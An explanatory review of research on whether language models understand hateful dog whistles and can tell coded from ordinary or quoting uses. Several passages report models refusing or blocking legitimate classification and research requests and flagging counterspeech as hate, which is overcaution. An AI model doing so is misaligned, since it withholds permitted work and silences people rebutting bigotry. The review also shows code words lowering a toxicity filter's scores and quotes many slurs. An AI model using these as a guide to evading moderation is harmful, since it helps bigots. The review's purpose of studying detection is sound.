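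A speaker can also use a true example to make a false generalization. Reagan's "welfare queen" was based on a real Chicago woman, Linda Taylor, who was convicted of welfare fraud. Checking the story would confirm that she existed and that Reagan inflated the sums, but it would reveal nothing about the typical welfare recipient, whom the argument was really about.

Naming people can also be mistaken for an ethnic attack. Alan Greenspan, Ben Bernanke and Janet Yellen, who are all Jewish, ran the Federal Reserve one after another from 1987 to 2018. An economist who says they kept interest rates too low is naming the people responsible. The list becomes suspicious when it follows ancestry instead of office, for example if the writer blames the same three for the high interest rates of the early 1980s, when Paul Volcker, who was not Jewish, was chairman. To notice this, a reader has to know who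 held the job and when.

The tests can also go wrong on the clearest of the four sentences, the line about the Rothschilds. A teacher might write it on a blackboard to show students what a conspiracy theory looks like. This is a reporting use, which repeats the words in order to condemn them. The Jerusalem Declaration does the same in the guideline that gives "The Rothschilds control the world" as an example of coded speech. A test based on the words alone would classify the declaration as antisemitic.

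## Do language models know what the code words mean?

A reader must know that "the Rothschilds" can stand for Jews in general before asking whether an ethnic reading explains a remark about them. A model needs the same knowledge to apply any of the tests above, so researchers began by checking whether models know what the code words mean. Mendelsohn and colleagues ran the first large check in 2023, on OpenAI's GPT-3.

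### The glossary test

The Allen Institute for AI's *Glossary of Dogwhistles* is the public version of a list of 340 dog whistles compiled from academic papers, news coverage, blogs and community wikis such as RationalWiki. Each entry gives a term's hidden meaning, the kind of person who uses it, a published explanation and a real example. The glossary classes 193 terms as formal, meaning they began offline or could appear in a politician's speech, like *family values*. The other 147 are online terms that a politician would be unlikely to use, like *cuckservative*. The glossary covers much more than economics, but its economic terms include *bankers* and *the Federal Reserve*.

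GPT-3 had to complete a sentence that gave a term followed by "means" or, in half the prompts, "secretly means". Each prompt opened with one of five published definitions of a dog whistle or with no definition. The researchers applied the resulting 12 prompts to 480 terms and variants, and Julia Mendelsohn judged whether each of the 5,760 answers contained the hidden meaning.

| Share of answers with the hidden meaning | "means" | "secretly means" |
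|---|---|---|
| No definition of a dog whistle | 8.5% | 29.6% |
| With a definition | 43.7% | 54.3% |

The 8.5 percent GPT-3 scored without a hint is a poor measure of what it knew, because anyone simply asked what *cosmopolitan* means should answer "worldly". The 54.3 percent it scored when told what to look for is a better measure of what it could recall. GPT-3 gave the right meaning at least once for 80.3 percent of the dog whistles, but that figure counts the best of twelve or more attempts, and a user who didn't already know the answer couldn't tell which attempt to believe.

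GPT-3 answered correctly 56.0 percent of the time on formal terms and 29.4 percent of the time on online ones. It readily explained *inner city*, *thug* and the *Kalergi Plan*, a supposed plot to replace white Europeans through immigration. It usually missed emojis, and company names such as *Skype* and *Yahoo* that users of the forum 4chan used in place of slurs. It also missed some antisemitic terms that look innocent, such as *early life*, the heading in Wikipedia biographies under which antisemites look for Jewish ancestry.

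The researchers also asked GPT-3 to list dog whistles, using 51 different requests. It produced 153 of the 340 terms in the glossary. It again did far better on formal terms, with 69.4 percent of them and only 12.9 percent of the online ones. The results also varied with the group that used the terms.

| Users of the code | Answers that gave the hidden meaning, all prompts | Formal terms that GPT-3 listed |
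|---|---|---|
| Islamophobic | 65.4% | 100% |
| Racist | 53.2% | 80.3% |
| Antisemitic | 46.2% | 71.7% |
| White supremacist | 44.8% | 83.3% |
| Transphobic | 22.9% | 44.8% |

The glossary has only 16 Islamophobic terms, so the perfect score in the top row means little. The antisemitic and racist rows are each based on more than 70 terms.

About two thirds of the terms that GPT-3 suggested most often were dog whistles. Many of its mistakes were conspiracy theories stated openly rather than in code, such as the claim that Jews were behind the September 11 attacks.

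The test of meanings had no control phrases. Every term in it had a hidden meaning, so a model that gave a sinister meaning for every phrase would have scored well. GPT-3 did well on *balance the budget* and *job creators*, which the glossary lists as conservative code, but most people who say they want to balance the budget mean it literally. A better test would include phrases with no known coded use and count how often the model invented a hidden meaning for them.

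A small trial with GPT-4 suggests that a model can link a coded phrase to the right group without knowing what the phrase means. Mendelsohn and colleagues gave it five real messages and told it to identify the dog whistle in each. One message asked "Did you see Kyle?", which sounds like "Sieg Heil". GPT-4 correctly connected the message with white supremacists, but it explained the connection through a hand sign unrelated to the phrase. It correctly explained Hawley's "cosmopolitan elite" and Ryan's "inner cities", though both speeches had already attracted much public commentary.

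### The same words in a toxicity filter

Many websites screen comments with a toxicity filter, a classifier that scores how offensive a text is likely to seem, rather than asking a chatbot what the comment means. Google's Perspective API scores a text from 0 to 1, estimating the probability that a reader would find it toxic. Mendelsohn and colleagues tested whether code words lower that score.

Researchers took 237 hateful sentences from HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate speech detectors, and replaced the name of the group with a blank, as in "[group] are disgusting." They filled the blanks with ordinary names such as *Jews*, with slurs, or with dog whistles such as *globalists* and *international bankers*, and sent the resulting 7,665 sentences to Perspective. The versions with dog whistles scored lower than the others on toxicity, severe toxicity and identity attacks. This held for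 antisemitic, racist and transphobic terms.

On average, Perspective gave sentences with slurs lower toxicity scores than the same sentences with the group's ordinary name. The gap was largest for antisemitic slurs, and the main exception was the N-word. Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest that Perspective may not have learned that the other slurs refer to groups of people.

The experiment shows that an antisemite can lower a post's score by replacing one word, but this doesn't mean Perspective scored the new sentences wrongly. Read literally, "International bankers are disgusting" insults people in a certain job, and it should score lower than "Jews are disgusting." The researchers knew that "bankers" meant Jews because they had made the substitution, but Perspective was given only the sentence. To give both versions the same score, Perspective would have to treat contempt for bankers as contempt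 for Jews, including from people who are angry about a bailout.

### The slang of two extremist forums

Most of the glossary's terms had already attracted outside attention. *IYKYK* (de Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025) instead drew its terms directly from 19.4 million posts on Stormfront, a white supremacist site, and Incels.is, a site for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate and blame women for it. Software picked out 3,050 candidate words from each forum. A doctoral researcher in sociology who specializes in the group then marked the words that would make an outsider more inclined to think the speaker belonged to it, which left 1,401 words for Incels and 399 for Stormfront.

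Seven open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, Mixtral and Qwen 2.5 families had to reproduce the expert's choices. Llama 3.3 did best, with F1 scores of 0.80 on the Incels words and 0.64 on the Stormfront words. The Incels words were easier partly because the forum's members build many of them from the same few pieces, such as the *-cel* in *gymcel*. Of the 1,401 words, 570 contained one of seven such pieces, and without those words the best score fell to 0.71.

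Adding sample posts to the prompt raised recall for most models but reduced precision. De Kock and colleagues suspect the prompt was responsible because it told the model that the posts came from the forum. A model told that a word appeared on Stormfront is more likely to call it extremist because of who wrote it, even when the word is ordinary.

Llama 3.3 also defined 300 words from each forum, using four prompts that gave it different amounts of help, and experts graded the 2,400 definitions. The model correctly defined 44.7 percent of the Incels words when the prompt gave only the word and said that it came from an online group, and 90.3 percent when the prompt named the forum and included ten posts that used the word. With ten posts, it correctly defined 73.5 percent of the Stormfront words, and most of the improvement came from the first post.

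Some of the errors involved Stormfront's abbreviations. Members of the Ku Klux Klan sign off with KLASP, which stands for "Klannish Loyalty a Sacred Principle," but Llama 3.3 expanded it as "Keep Loyalty And Safety Paramount." In a few cases the model refused to define a word because it was hateful, mostly when the prompt left out that the request was for research.

These scores can't be treated as scores on dog whistles, because the lists also include newly coined words, names of people the group admires and slang about harmless subjects. People who see *gymcel* for the first time know that they don't understand it, but they think they understand *globalist*, and a model may make the same mistake. For example, *Apache* refers to a joke that mocks transgender people, but all ten sample posts for it were about actual helicopters, so they steered the model to the wrong definition.

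### Memory or inference?

Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest two ways GPT-3 could have learned the codes. It may have picked up their meanings from posts by extremists, which its training data probably included, as the data for its predecessor GPT-2 did. Or it may have memorized articles and social media posts that expose a term and explain it. The researchers propose an experiment that would control whether the training data contained such explanations, but leave it to others.

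Their own results fit the second account better. GPT-3 did best on formal terms, which journalists and scholars write about, and among the racist terms it did well on those that outsiders discuss most. A test based on this glossary could hardly show anything else, because its compilers included only terms with a published explanation, which excludes any that appear only in their users' posts.

Some evidence suggests that models also learn from users' own posts. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained versions of a small open model, Olmo-1B, on data with varying amounts of text from 4chan. Versions trained on more 4chan text were better at detecting toxic statements. de Kock and colleagues obtained a similar effect by continuing to train a classifier on posts from their forum dataset. Its F1 score for rating how radical a text was rose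 from 0.57 to as much as 0.62, even though the texts it rated came mainly from jihadist and alt-right sources, not from Incels. Both experiments measured whether a model could recognize hostile text in general, and neither tested whether it knew what a particular code word meant.

Developers often remove toxic text from training data so that their models will not imitate it. de Kock and colleagues point out that this makes models worse at tasks such as spotting extremism. It may also affect which codes a model learns. A filter would probably discard forum posts more readily than newspaper articles about them, so the model would mainly learn the codes that journalists had noticed.

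The ten-post experiment shows that a model can also infer a word's meaning from examples in the prompt. Sometimes it needs no examples because the word itself reveals its meaning. In *Decoding Islamophobic Discourse*, Mustafa, Dupart and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-4 understood a set of anti-Muslim terms from 4chan, Gab and similar sites. Most are misspellings of "Muslim" or "Islam" that include a word for dirt, urine or vermin, so the target and the contempt are both visible. The same posters also use the common name *Abdul* as an insult, but nothing in the name reveals that.

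Context is least useful for inferring a code word's meaning when the ordinary meaning also fits the sentence. Ten posts about *international bankers* from a neo-Nazi site would probably reveal the coded meaning, but ten sentences from campaign speeches might not, because every one of them could be about banks. A model that interprets *international bankers* as code in those speeches must be using something it learned from other text.

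### New terms and other languages

If models mostly learn codes from published explanations, they should do badly on terms newer than their training data. Nobody seems to have measured this for bigoted code words, but *KoAGE* (2026) measures it for new Korean words in general. Given only the word, proprietary models defined 34.7 percent of the words that appeared before their training data ended and 11.1 percent of the words that appeared later. Seeing the word used in a sentence raised scores by about 20 percentage points, but the models still couldn't define about two thirds of the later words.

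Models also did poorly on words that were recent but not brand new. The five that *KoAGE* compares could define only 13 to 30 percent of the words from the last year of their training data, regardless of their general ability, probably because little had yet been written about those words.

Dog whistles probably lengthen the delay, because their users have a reason to keep them out of print. *Who leads?* (Boholm, Rettenegger and colleagues, 2025) followed political dog whistles through Swedish online communities and found signs that terms tied to radical ideologies spread from radical forums to less radical ones. If so, a code would circulate among insiders for some time before it reached the people who write explanatory articles.

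The glossary also covers only English terms, nearly all from American politics. On some French forums, *Suédois* (Swedes) is a sarcastic name for people of North African or Middle Eastern descent. *ToxiFrench* (2025) cites a comment that something costs no more than "teachers and Swedes." OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini explained it as a comparison of prices. *ToxiFrench* notes that a French reader who did not know the code would probably have made the same mistake.

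Chatbots' general handling of antisemitism also varies by language. In March 2026 the Anti-Defamation League (ADL) put eight prompts about antisemitism and the war with Iran to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok in English and Persian. All four rejected antisemitic conspiracy theories better in English. The ADL graded the answers but did not ask about code words, so the results don't show whether the Persian answers were worse because the models knew less. Language may matter less for the economic codes than for slang, since the Rothschild legend and the *Protocols* have circulated in many languages for a century and people have written about them in most of those languages.

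### Models of 2025 and 2026

No published study appears to have repeated the glossary test on a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest is *Can LLMs Hear the Dogwhistle?* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which put the glossary's terms into prompts for ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It graded how harmful the replies were, but a reply can be harmless or harmful whether or not the model knows what the term means. Kruk and colleagues tested whether models recognize code words in real sentences, which is a different skill, and used models from 2024 or earlier.

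*Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a broader range of coded language. The researchers collected 2,000 recent posts from TikTok and Bluesky and had two people mark every expression that disguised a sensitive meaning. Just under 45 percent of the posts contained at least one. Most of the paper's examples concern sex or drugs, such as a row of emojis that stands for "porn star." The researchers then asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 to find the disguised expressions, with and without a description of 11 ways to hide a meaning, including new spellings, emojis and existing words with a new sense.

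| Model | Posts judged correctly, no description | Posts judged correctly, with description | Coded expressions found, no description | Coded expressions found, with description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5% | 84.3% | 48% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 83.2% | 62% | 66% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 79.8% | 82.8% | 53% | 59% |

Even with the description, the models missed a third or more of the disguised expressions. The description helped GPT-5.4 most, though far less than a definition had helped GPT-3. The test did not require the models to say what an expression meant, and Firoozfar and colleagues deliberately ignored whether the hidden meaning was hostile, so their results are a poor guide to whether GPT-5.4 can explain *globalist*. It very probably can, since GPT-3 already knew many antisemitic codes and many more explanations have been published since.

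Repeating the glossary test now would raise a problem that Mendelsohn and colleagues did not have. The glossary has been online since 2023, with the hidden meaning next to each term, so a recent model may have been trained on the answers. A high score would still be useful to a moderator who cares about those 340 terms. To find out whether a model can understand a code that nobody has explained, researchers would need terms that came into use after its training data ended, as *KoAGE* did with Korean words, and they would need to find them before journalists report on them.

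## Can models tell a coded use from an ordinary use of the same words?

A model that can explain *globalist* still has to decide whether a particular sentence about globalists concerns Jews or trade policy. In 2024, Kruk and colleagues found that models given single sentences without any help often missed the code or misread it. When the researchers named the word and its hidden meaning, GPT-4 did well enough that they used it to build Silent Signals, a dataset of 16,550 coded examples.

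### One hundred sentences, three questions

The unaided test used 100 sentences from Reddit and congressional records. Fifty contained a dog whistle from the glossary by Mendelsohn and colleagues, 25 used one of the glossary's words in its ordinary sense, and 25 contained none of them. For each sentence, a model had to decide whether a dog whistle was present, identify the words and explain their meaning. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, Gemini from Google, and Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral. Each took the test with and without worked examples in the prompt.

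Kruk and colleagues also hired 62 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay. They chose the words and the definitions from lists of seven options, while the models had to write their own answers. The table gives the F1 scores.

| | Is a dog whistle present? | Which words? | What do they mean? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
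| GPT-3.5, with examples | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4, with examples | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Mixtral, no examples | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Mixtral, with examples | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Gemini, no examples | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Gemini, with examples | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

Every score falls from left to right, and GPT-4's falls furthest when it had no examples. Without them, it flagged about 45 of the 50 coded sentences but named the right words in only about 20 of those and explained them correctly in about 15, so the flags alone greatly overstate how much it understood. Models often pointed to some other phrase that was provocative but not coded.

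GPT-4's results also imply about ten false positives among the 50 harmless sentences. Kruk and colleagues don't say how these errors were split, but if all ten fell on the 25 sentences that used a listed word innocently, GPT-4 mistook about 40 percent of those for code.

A simple word search that flagged every sentence containing a glossary term would catch all 50 coded sentences and wrongly flag the 25 ordinary uses, for an F1 score of 0.80. If it also copied out the glossary's definitions, it would score 0.80 on all three questions and beat every model on the last two. The comparison unfairly favors the search because the researchers took the coded terms from the same glossary. Still, only a quarter of the test concerned ordinary uses of suspicious words, and the rest mostly measured familiarity with the glossary.

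The models outscored the crowd workers, except that Mixtral without examples scored slightly lower on the first question. This is weak evidence of how the models compare with a trained moderator, because the workers stood in for the general public, most of whom are by definition in the out-group. The two members of the research team who labeled the sentences worked separately and disagreed on fewer than five.

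### Sorting ten sentences at a time

Kruk and colleagues then gave the models the narrower task from the ten-sentence example, sorting sentences that all contain the same dog whistle into coded and ordinary uses. The prompt included the dog whistle's hidden meaning and Wikipedia's definition of a dog whistle, and it required the model to explain each decision. The researchers ran each prompt three or five times, in separate conversations, and kept only the labels that were the same every time.

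The test set had 124 sentences covering 13 terms. Twelve of the terms had nine or ten sentences each, and *jogger*, which some racists use for Black people, had four. GPT-4 did best, with 96.2 percent precision on the coded uses.

Counting a sentence as coded only if every repeated run flags it raises precision but lowers recall. In a made-up example, a set has four coded and six ordinary sentences, and a model flags each coded sentence 80 percent of the time and each ordinary one 20 percent of the time. A single run flags on average 3.2 coded sentences and 1.2 ordinary ones, so precision is about 73 percent. The chance that three runs all flag a coded sentence is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 percent, compared with under 1 percent for an ordinary sentence. Precision rises to about 98 percent, but the model misses nearly half of the coded sentences. With five runs, it misses two thirds.

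Running a model on the same sentence several times removes only the mistakes that vary from run to run. When Kruk and colleagues made the models' output less random, precision dropped by as much as 10 points, perhaps because the runs then repeated the same mistakes.

Gemini had done best on the unaided test but did badly at sorting, and its results got worse with more runs because its answers kept changing. Google's software blocked some of its answers even after the researchers turned off the adjustable safety settings. Sentences containing "terrorists" or "groomers" were common triggers. Mixtral sometimes declined to answer, for instance about "fatherless", and cooperated only when the prompt described the job as content moderation.

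Sorting is easier than the unaided test, partly because the prompt names the suspicious word, so the model can't pick the wrong phrase. The model also doesn't have to know the code. When Kruk and colleagues asked GPT-4 to define dog whistles without any context, it got 69 percent fully right, and showing it three to seven coded sentences didn't raise the figure. Finally, a model given ten sentences can compare how well the hidden meaning fits each one. For example, *soy* makes sense as an insult to liberal men in a remark about someone's face, but not in a recipe.

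The method therefore works only if someone already knows the code. It suits a researcher with a glossary and a collection of old speeches, but a moderator who has never heard of a term cannot write the prompt.

### From 124 sentences to 16,550

Silent Signals draws on speeches in Congress from 1900 to 2023 and comments from 45 controversial Reddit forums. The researchers searched these for more than 1,000 spellings and variants of the glossary's terms and found about 7.1 million matches. They ran GPT-4 three times on a random sample of about 100,000 matches and kept an excerpt only if GPT-4 labeled it coded every time. They kept about one in six, 13,220 from Reddit and 3,330 from Congress, covering 298 dog whistles. Each excerpt comes with its date and supposed meaning, and the speeches also include the speaker's name and party.

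This is a large improvement on counting matches, the method Mendelsohn and colleagues used for their chart of racial dog whistles in Congress. But Kruk and colleagues left *federal reserve*, *XX*, *based* and *single* out of the congressional sample they gave GPT-4, because nearly every use was innocent and a first look had found no coded ones. The decision saved money and was probably right about most speeches. However, Silent Signals therefore provides no evidence on whether GPT-4 can tell a senator's complaint about interest rates from a conspiracy theory about the Federal Reserve.

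The researchers then checked 400 of the surviving examples by hand and found that 85.3 percent were right, compared with 95.7 percent on their test sentences.

Some of the rejected examples were coded, but with a different meaning from the one in the glossary. The glossary lists *terrorist* as an Islamophobic term implying that Muslims as a whole are a threat. One Reddit user, annoyed that a 2023 film about the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles had made a character seem gay, concluded that "the terrorists have truly won", meaning liberals. GPT-4 correctly identified the word as hostile code but mistook its target. Counting such cases as correct raises the figure to 89.4 percent.

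Most of the remaining 10.6 percent came from people who mentioned the coded idea without endorsing it, or who used a dog whistle unintentionally.

The check covered only the excerpts GPT-4 had kept. Nobody examined a sample of the roughly 83,000 it had set aside, so we don't know how many of those contained coded uses. The dataset is a collection of probable examples, and its size is not a reliable measure of how common dog whistles are.

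### When people repeat the code to object to it

Kruk and colleagues illustrate the problem with two speeches. In 2001, Representative Cynthia McKinney warned of unease in the Muslim world that the United States would turn its "terrorist campaign into a war against Islam". This is a reporting use because she described the prejudice in order to oppose it. By contrast, the researchers class Senator Robert Byrd's 2003 reference to "terrorists lying in wait for the chance to cripple our economy" as an intentional dog whistle against Muslims.

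The label on Byrd's sentence is hard to defend. He doesn't mention Muslims, and less than two years after the attacks of September 11, an American senator had an obvious reason to worry about actual terrorists. The sentence makes sense without reading "terrorists" as code for Muslims. If the people who checked the 400 examples accepted other examples like this one, the 85.3 percent figure is too high.

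McKinney's sentence puts *terrorist* and *Islam* side by side, which brings it closer to the hidden meaning than Byrd's and helps explain the error. A speaker using a dog whistle leaves the hostile part unsaid, but a critic exposing it has to spell it out, as in "when he says international bankers, he means Jews". If a model compares each sentence with the supplied meaning, the critic's will match best. The prompt gave GPT-4 no instruction to treat quotation or criticism differently.

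Models make the same mistake with open bigotry. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) collected hateful statements and replies that experts had written to rebut them. In one reply, an expert says that the charge of Jewish greed comes from medieval stereotypes and has nothing to do with how Jews handle money. The table shows the share of these replies that each detector wrongly classified as hateful.

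| Detector | Rebuttals flagged as hate speech |
|---|---|
| Perspective API, toxicity score | 20.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.1% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% |

GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12.2 percent of the replies defending Jews, but only 1.2 percent of those defending women and 0.8 percent of those defending migrants. Gligorić and colleagues attribute this to models reacting to certain group names wherever they appear. If platforms removed flagged posts, people who argue against economic antisemitism would lose more of their posts than people who argue against sexism.

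A better prompt prevented most of these errors. The researchers explained the difference between using hateful language and mentioning it, added examples, and told GPT-4 to work through the question before answering. Its false positive rate on rebuttals fell from 8.9 to 1.6 percent, while the share of hateful statements it caught fell only from 80.0 to 77.6 percent. The same instructions would be easy to add to a dog-whistle prompt, but they might work less well on coded statements, because the hateful statements in this experiment were mostly explicit.

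Some newer models still have the problem. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) ran four Chinese models in September 2026 on the 3,728 test cases of HateCheck, which also supplied the sentences for the Perspective test described earlier. All four had a balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on hateful texts and on harmless ones, of at least 0.95. But one of them, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, flagged 27 of the 173 texts that quote hate speech in order to challenge it. In its explanations, it often identified the words as a quotation but still faulted the text for repeating them. Unlike GPT-4, it flagged such texts about equally often whichever group the quoted speech targeted.

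### What 13 terms can show about welfare and banking

The sorting test shows that GPT-4 can separate clear coded uses from clear ordinary ones when someone supplies the meaning. But the test is small: a precision of 96.2 percent corresponds to one mistake in 26 flagged sentences, or two in 52, so one more mistake would have lowered the score by two to four points. *Making FETCH! Happen* (Sasse et al., 2025), which introduces a benchmark for discovering unlisted dog whistles, describes the detection work as preliminary.

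The score also combines all 13 terms, and the surrounding words help more with some terms than others. A sentence that uses *soy* as an insult is about a man rather than food, so the topic alone is nearly enough to identify the coded use. The topic doesn't help with *welfare*, because the coded and ordinary uses both appear in arguments about benefits, work and taxes. A senator who says that welfare discourages people from working might be appealing to racial resentment or stating a view about incentives, in exactly the same words. A model could therefore do badly on terms like *welfare* and still get a high average by doing very well on terms like *soy*.

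The researchers' choice of test sentences makes this worse. They dropped the few that their two annotators disagreed about. Since there were few disagreements, most of the sentences were probably clear to begin with, and the sentence about international bankers running the Federal Reserve would not fit well in such a set.

Silent Signals does include the disputed sentences, though. Kruk and colleagues quote the historian Andrew Seal, who asked whether the Populists' attacks on greedy bankers were aimed at Jews or whether the association was buried so deep that the Populists didn't notice it. They say it remains unclear how far intention defines a dog whistle. Of the scholars they cite, Saul allows for unintentional dog whistles, while Haney-López, like Wetts and Willer, treats intention as essential. Anyone who trains a detector on the dataset adopts Saul's view, perhaps without knowing it,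 and the detector may learn to label angry sentences about bankers as antisemitic.

The dataset's history of welfare talk needs the same caution. In the dataset, racist dog whistles in Congress rise from the start of the civil rights movement and peak in years of major welfare and tax legislation, such as 1996, when Congress rewrote the federal welfare system. Kruk and colleagues take this match with political events as a sign that the data are useful. Coded appeals may well have increased in those years, but members of Congress also use the word *welfare* far more often when they are debating a welfare bill. If GPT-4 wrongly flagged 5 percent of ordinary uses, tripling those uses would triple the false positives, and the chart would show a peak even if nobody used more code. Comparing the flagged share of all *welfare* excerpts in each year would help to separate the two explanations.

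### Later tests in context

Other researchers have since tested models on words in context, mostly with slightly different questions. de Kock and colleagues gave seven open models posts from Stormfront and Incels.is and had them list the insider language in each post. The scores were close to those for judging the words alone. However, any word on the expert's list counted as insider language in every post, so a model that treated every *fob* as a slur for immigrants would have been marked correct, even in a post about keys.

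Brook and Markov (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, used a language model to supply background knowledge and a separate classifier to label the tweets. Their data were 21,480 tweets from the accounts of known hate groups. Other researchers had labeled about a third of the tweets as implicit hate speech. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote a short note on the people, events and implied meanings in each tweet. The prompt did not mention hate speech, so that the notes would not give away the answer. A small classifier then took each tweet and its note together as input.

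The notes raised the classifier's average F1 score from 0.72 to 0.75. Gemini scored 0.70 when it judged the tweets itself, slightly worse than the classifier without notes. So background knowledge helped a little, but much less than the exact hidden meaning seems to have helped GPT-4. The classifier had also trained on thousands of tweets from the same accounts, so it may have succeeded partly by learning how those groups write.

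Definitions can also make a model miss hostility. Hy4 Preview, one of the models Wang and Song tested, was already somewhat more likely to miss hostility in sentences about immigrants than in the same sentences about other groups. It classed "Allowing any more immigrants into government will ruin our country" as legitimate commentary on immigration policy. When the researchers added HateCheck's own definition of hate speech, which covers national origin but doesn't mention immigrants, the gap grew from 2.9 to 6.7 percentage points. The model's explanations included the fact that immigrants were not on the list. Similarly, if a moderator gives a model only one hidden meaning for *terrorist*, the model could miss hostility in other uses of the word.

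Some of the TikTok and Bluesky posts that Firoozfar and colleagues collected give an existing word a new sense, as most dog whistles do. GPT-5.4 caught 56 percent of these posts, and 71 percent when the prompt described the study's 11 ways of hiding a meaning. That was still its lowest score for any of the 11, compared with 94 percent for altered spellings. The description also lowered its precision, the share of flagged expressions that human annotators had marked too, from 79 to 71 percent. Coded posts about bankers or welfare may well be harder to catch, because a coded use of *welfare* doesn't change the topic, while a hidden reference to sex or drugs usually does.

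## How well do models detect antisemitic text, and does a definition help?

GPT-4 was good at telling coded uses of a word from ordinary ones when the prompt explained the word's hidden meaning. Moderators usually start with a broader policy that defines antisemitism, and want a model to apply it to anything users post. The best models now agree with expert labels on most posts that mention Jews or Israel. Adding a definition to the prompt has helped some models and made others worse, while instructions to check for quotation and sarcasm have helped more reliably. The tests include few posts about bankers or globalists that don't mention Jews, so the scores mostly measure how well models detect open antisemitism.

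### Four keywords and two experts

The most detailed test of definitions used *Antisemitism on Twitter* (2024), a dataset from Indiana University's Institute for the Study of Contemporary Antisemitism. It contains 11,311 English tweets from 2019 to 2023, which researchers found by searching for four keywords. Annotators marked 1,953 of them, or 17 percent, as antisemitic under the IHRA definition.

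| Keyword | Tweets | Marked antisemitic |
|---|---|---|
| Jews | 6,365 | 11% |
| Israel | 4,134 | 16% |
| ZioNazi | 529 | 88% |
| Kikes | 283 | 34% |

*ZioNazi* equates Zionists with Nazis, and *kikes* is an old slur for Jews. Only a third of the tweets containing *kikes* were antisemitic, partly because many objected to the word's use.

In *Antisemitic Messages*, by Jikeli, Karali and colleagues, two trained annotators looked at each tweet along with its images, links and thread. To mark it as antisemitic, they had to choose the passage of the IHRA definition that applied, and they could tick a box if they personally disagreed with the result. They then discussed their differences, and the few tweets they still disagreed on were dropped. Before these discussions, their kappa was 0.66, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, so even trained people using the same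 definition initially disagreed on a fair number of tweets.

The collection included only tweets with one of the four keywords in the text or in a username, so it could include "Jews own the banks" but not "globalist bankers own Congress". Steffen, Pustet and Mihaljević (2024), in *Algorithms Against Antisemitism*, give an idea of how much such a search misses, using comments from news sites and social media that the Berlin annotators had gathered without keywords. Of about 3,500 that were antisemitic on their face, 28 percent contained no form of "Jew" or "Israel", though some may have used other telltale words, such as "Zionist".

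Those comments also scored low on the Perspective API, which Google is retiring. Their median score for attacks on identity was 0.49, compared with 0.59 for harmless comments that did mention Jews or Israel. A moderator who removed the highest-scoring comments first would tend to delete harmless remarks about Jews before antisemitic ones that avoided the word.

### Eight models and five prompts

In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025) tested eight open models on the Indiana tweets, 11,315 by their count. The models were released between July 2024 and March 2025. Six were ordinary chat models, two each from Google (Gemma), Meta (Llama) and the French company Mistral. The other two, QwQ 32B and a version of Llama 70B retrained by the Chinese company DeepSeek, write out their reasoning before they answer. The "B" in these names stands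 for billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training.

Each model had to give a yes or no answer for each tweet under five prompts:

1. The bare question of whether the tweet is antisemitic
2. The question with the two-sentence IHRA definition
3. The question with the definition, its eleven examples and the explanatory text around them
4. The definition and examples with the instruction "Let's think step by step"
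5. A guided prompt, which adds five checks to the definition and examples

The five checks imitate how a trained annotator works. The model breaks the tweet into parts and looks for sarcasm, criticism, coded language, quotation and news reporting. It asks whether the author is promoting antisemitism or raising awareness of it. It then compares the tweet with the IHRA definition and examples, and finally judges whether the author's attitude toward Jews is favorable.

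Llama 70B did best, with an F1 score of 0.66 when it used the guided prompt and the researchers took the majority of its 30 answers for each tweet. It scored 0.57 with the definition and examples, whether or not the prompt told it to think step by step. Mistral 24B and QwQ reached 0.58 with the guided prompt. Flagging every tweet would score 0.29. Undergraduates at Indiana who labeled four of the earlier samples scored between 0.23 and 0.52, so the better models probably detect antisemitic tweets at least as well as untrained people.

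The two-sentence definition changed little. Most models stayed level or got slightly worse, and only QwQ improved, by 0.03. The eleven examples helped most models but lowered the scores of Llama 8B and Mistral 24B. This happened whether the researchers ran each prompt once, averaged five runs or took a vote of 30. The step-by-step instruction also had mixed effects. The guided prompt beat it for every model in the 30-vote test, by 0.03 to 0.13.

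Patel and colleagues suggest that Llama 8B and Mistral 24B had seen less of the IHRA definition in training, since neither mentioned it when asked to define antisemitism. This can't be the whole explanation, because the DeepSeek model didn't mention it either, yet the examples improved its score.

Tests of the five checks suggest another reason. The researchers removed the checks one at a time, and scores fell when they removed the check for sarcasm and quotation, the question of whether the tweet promotes antisemitism or raises awareness of it, or the judgment of the author's attitude. Breaking the tweet into parts helped only Mistral 8B. Removing the reminder to follow the IHRA definition seems to have improved most models' scores.

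All three useful checks are about how the author uses an idea. The IHRA examples list antisemitic ideas, such as the myth that Jews control the economy, but give no advice on people who quote or mock those ideas. The ideas probably appeared many times in the models' training data, so listing them added little. A list may even make results worse if a model searches each tweet for a match and stops when it finds one.

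A definition can also fail to help because the model gives no usable answer. Llama 8B sometimes misread a request to classify a tweet as a request to write antisemitic posts, and refused. The guided prompt cut its refusals to 0.07 percent. Gemma 12B gave unusable answers for 15 percent of tweets across the five prompts, often replying "Potentially" instead of yes or no.

### A prompt against a specially trained model

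Patel and colleagues also compared Llama 70B with a version of GPT-3.5 that Steffen and colleagues had fine-tuned, or trained further, on labeled English comments from the Berlin project. The comparison used an earlier version of the Indiana collection with 6,941 tweets.

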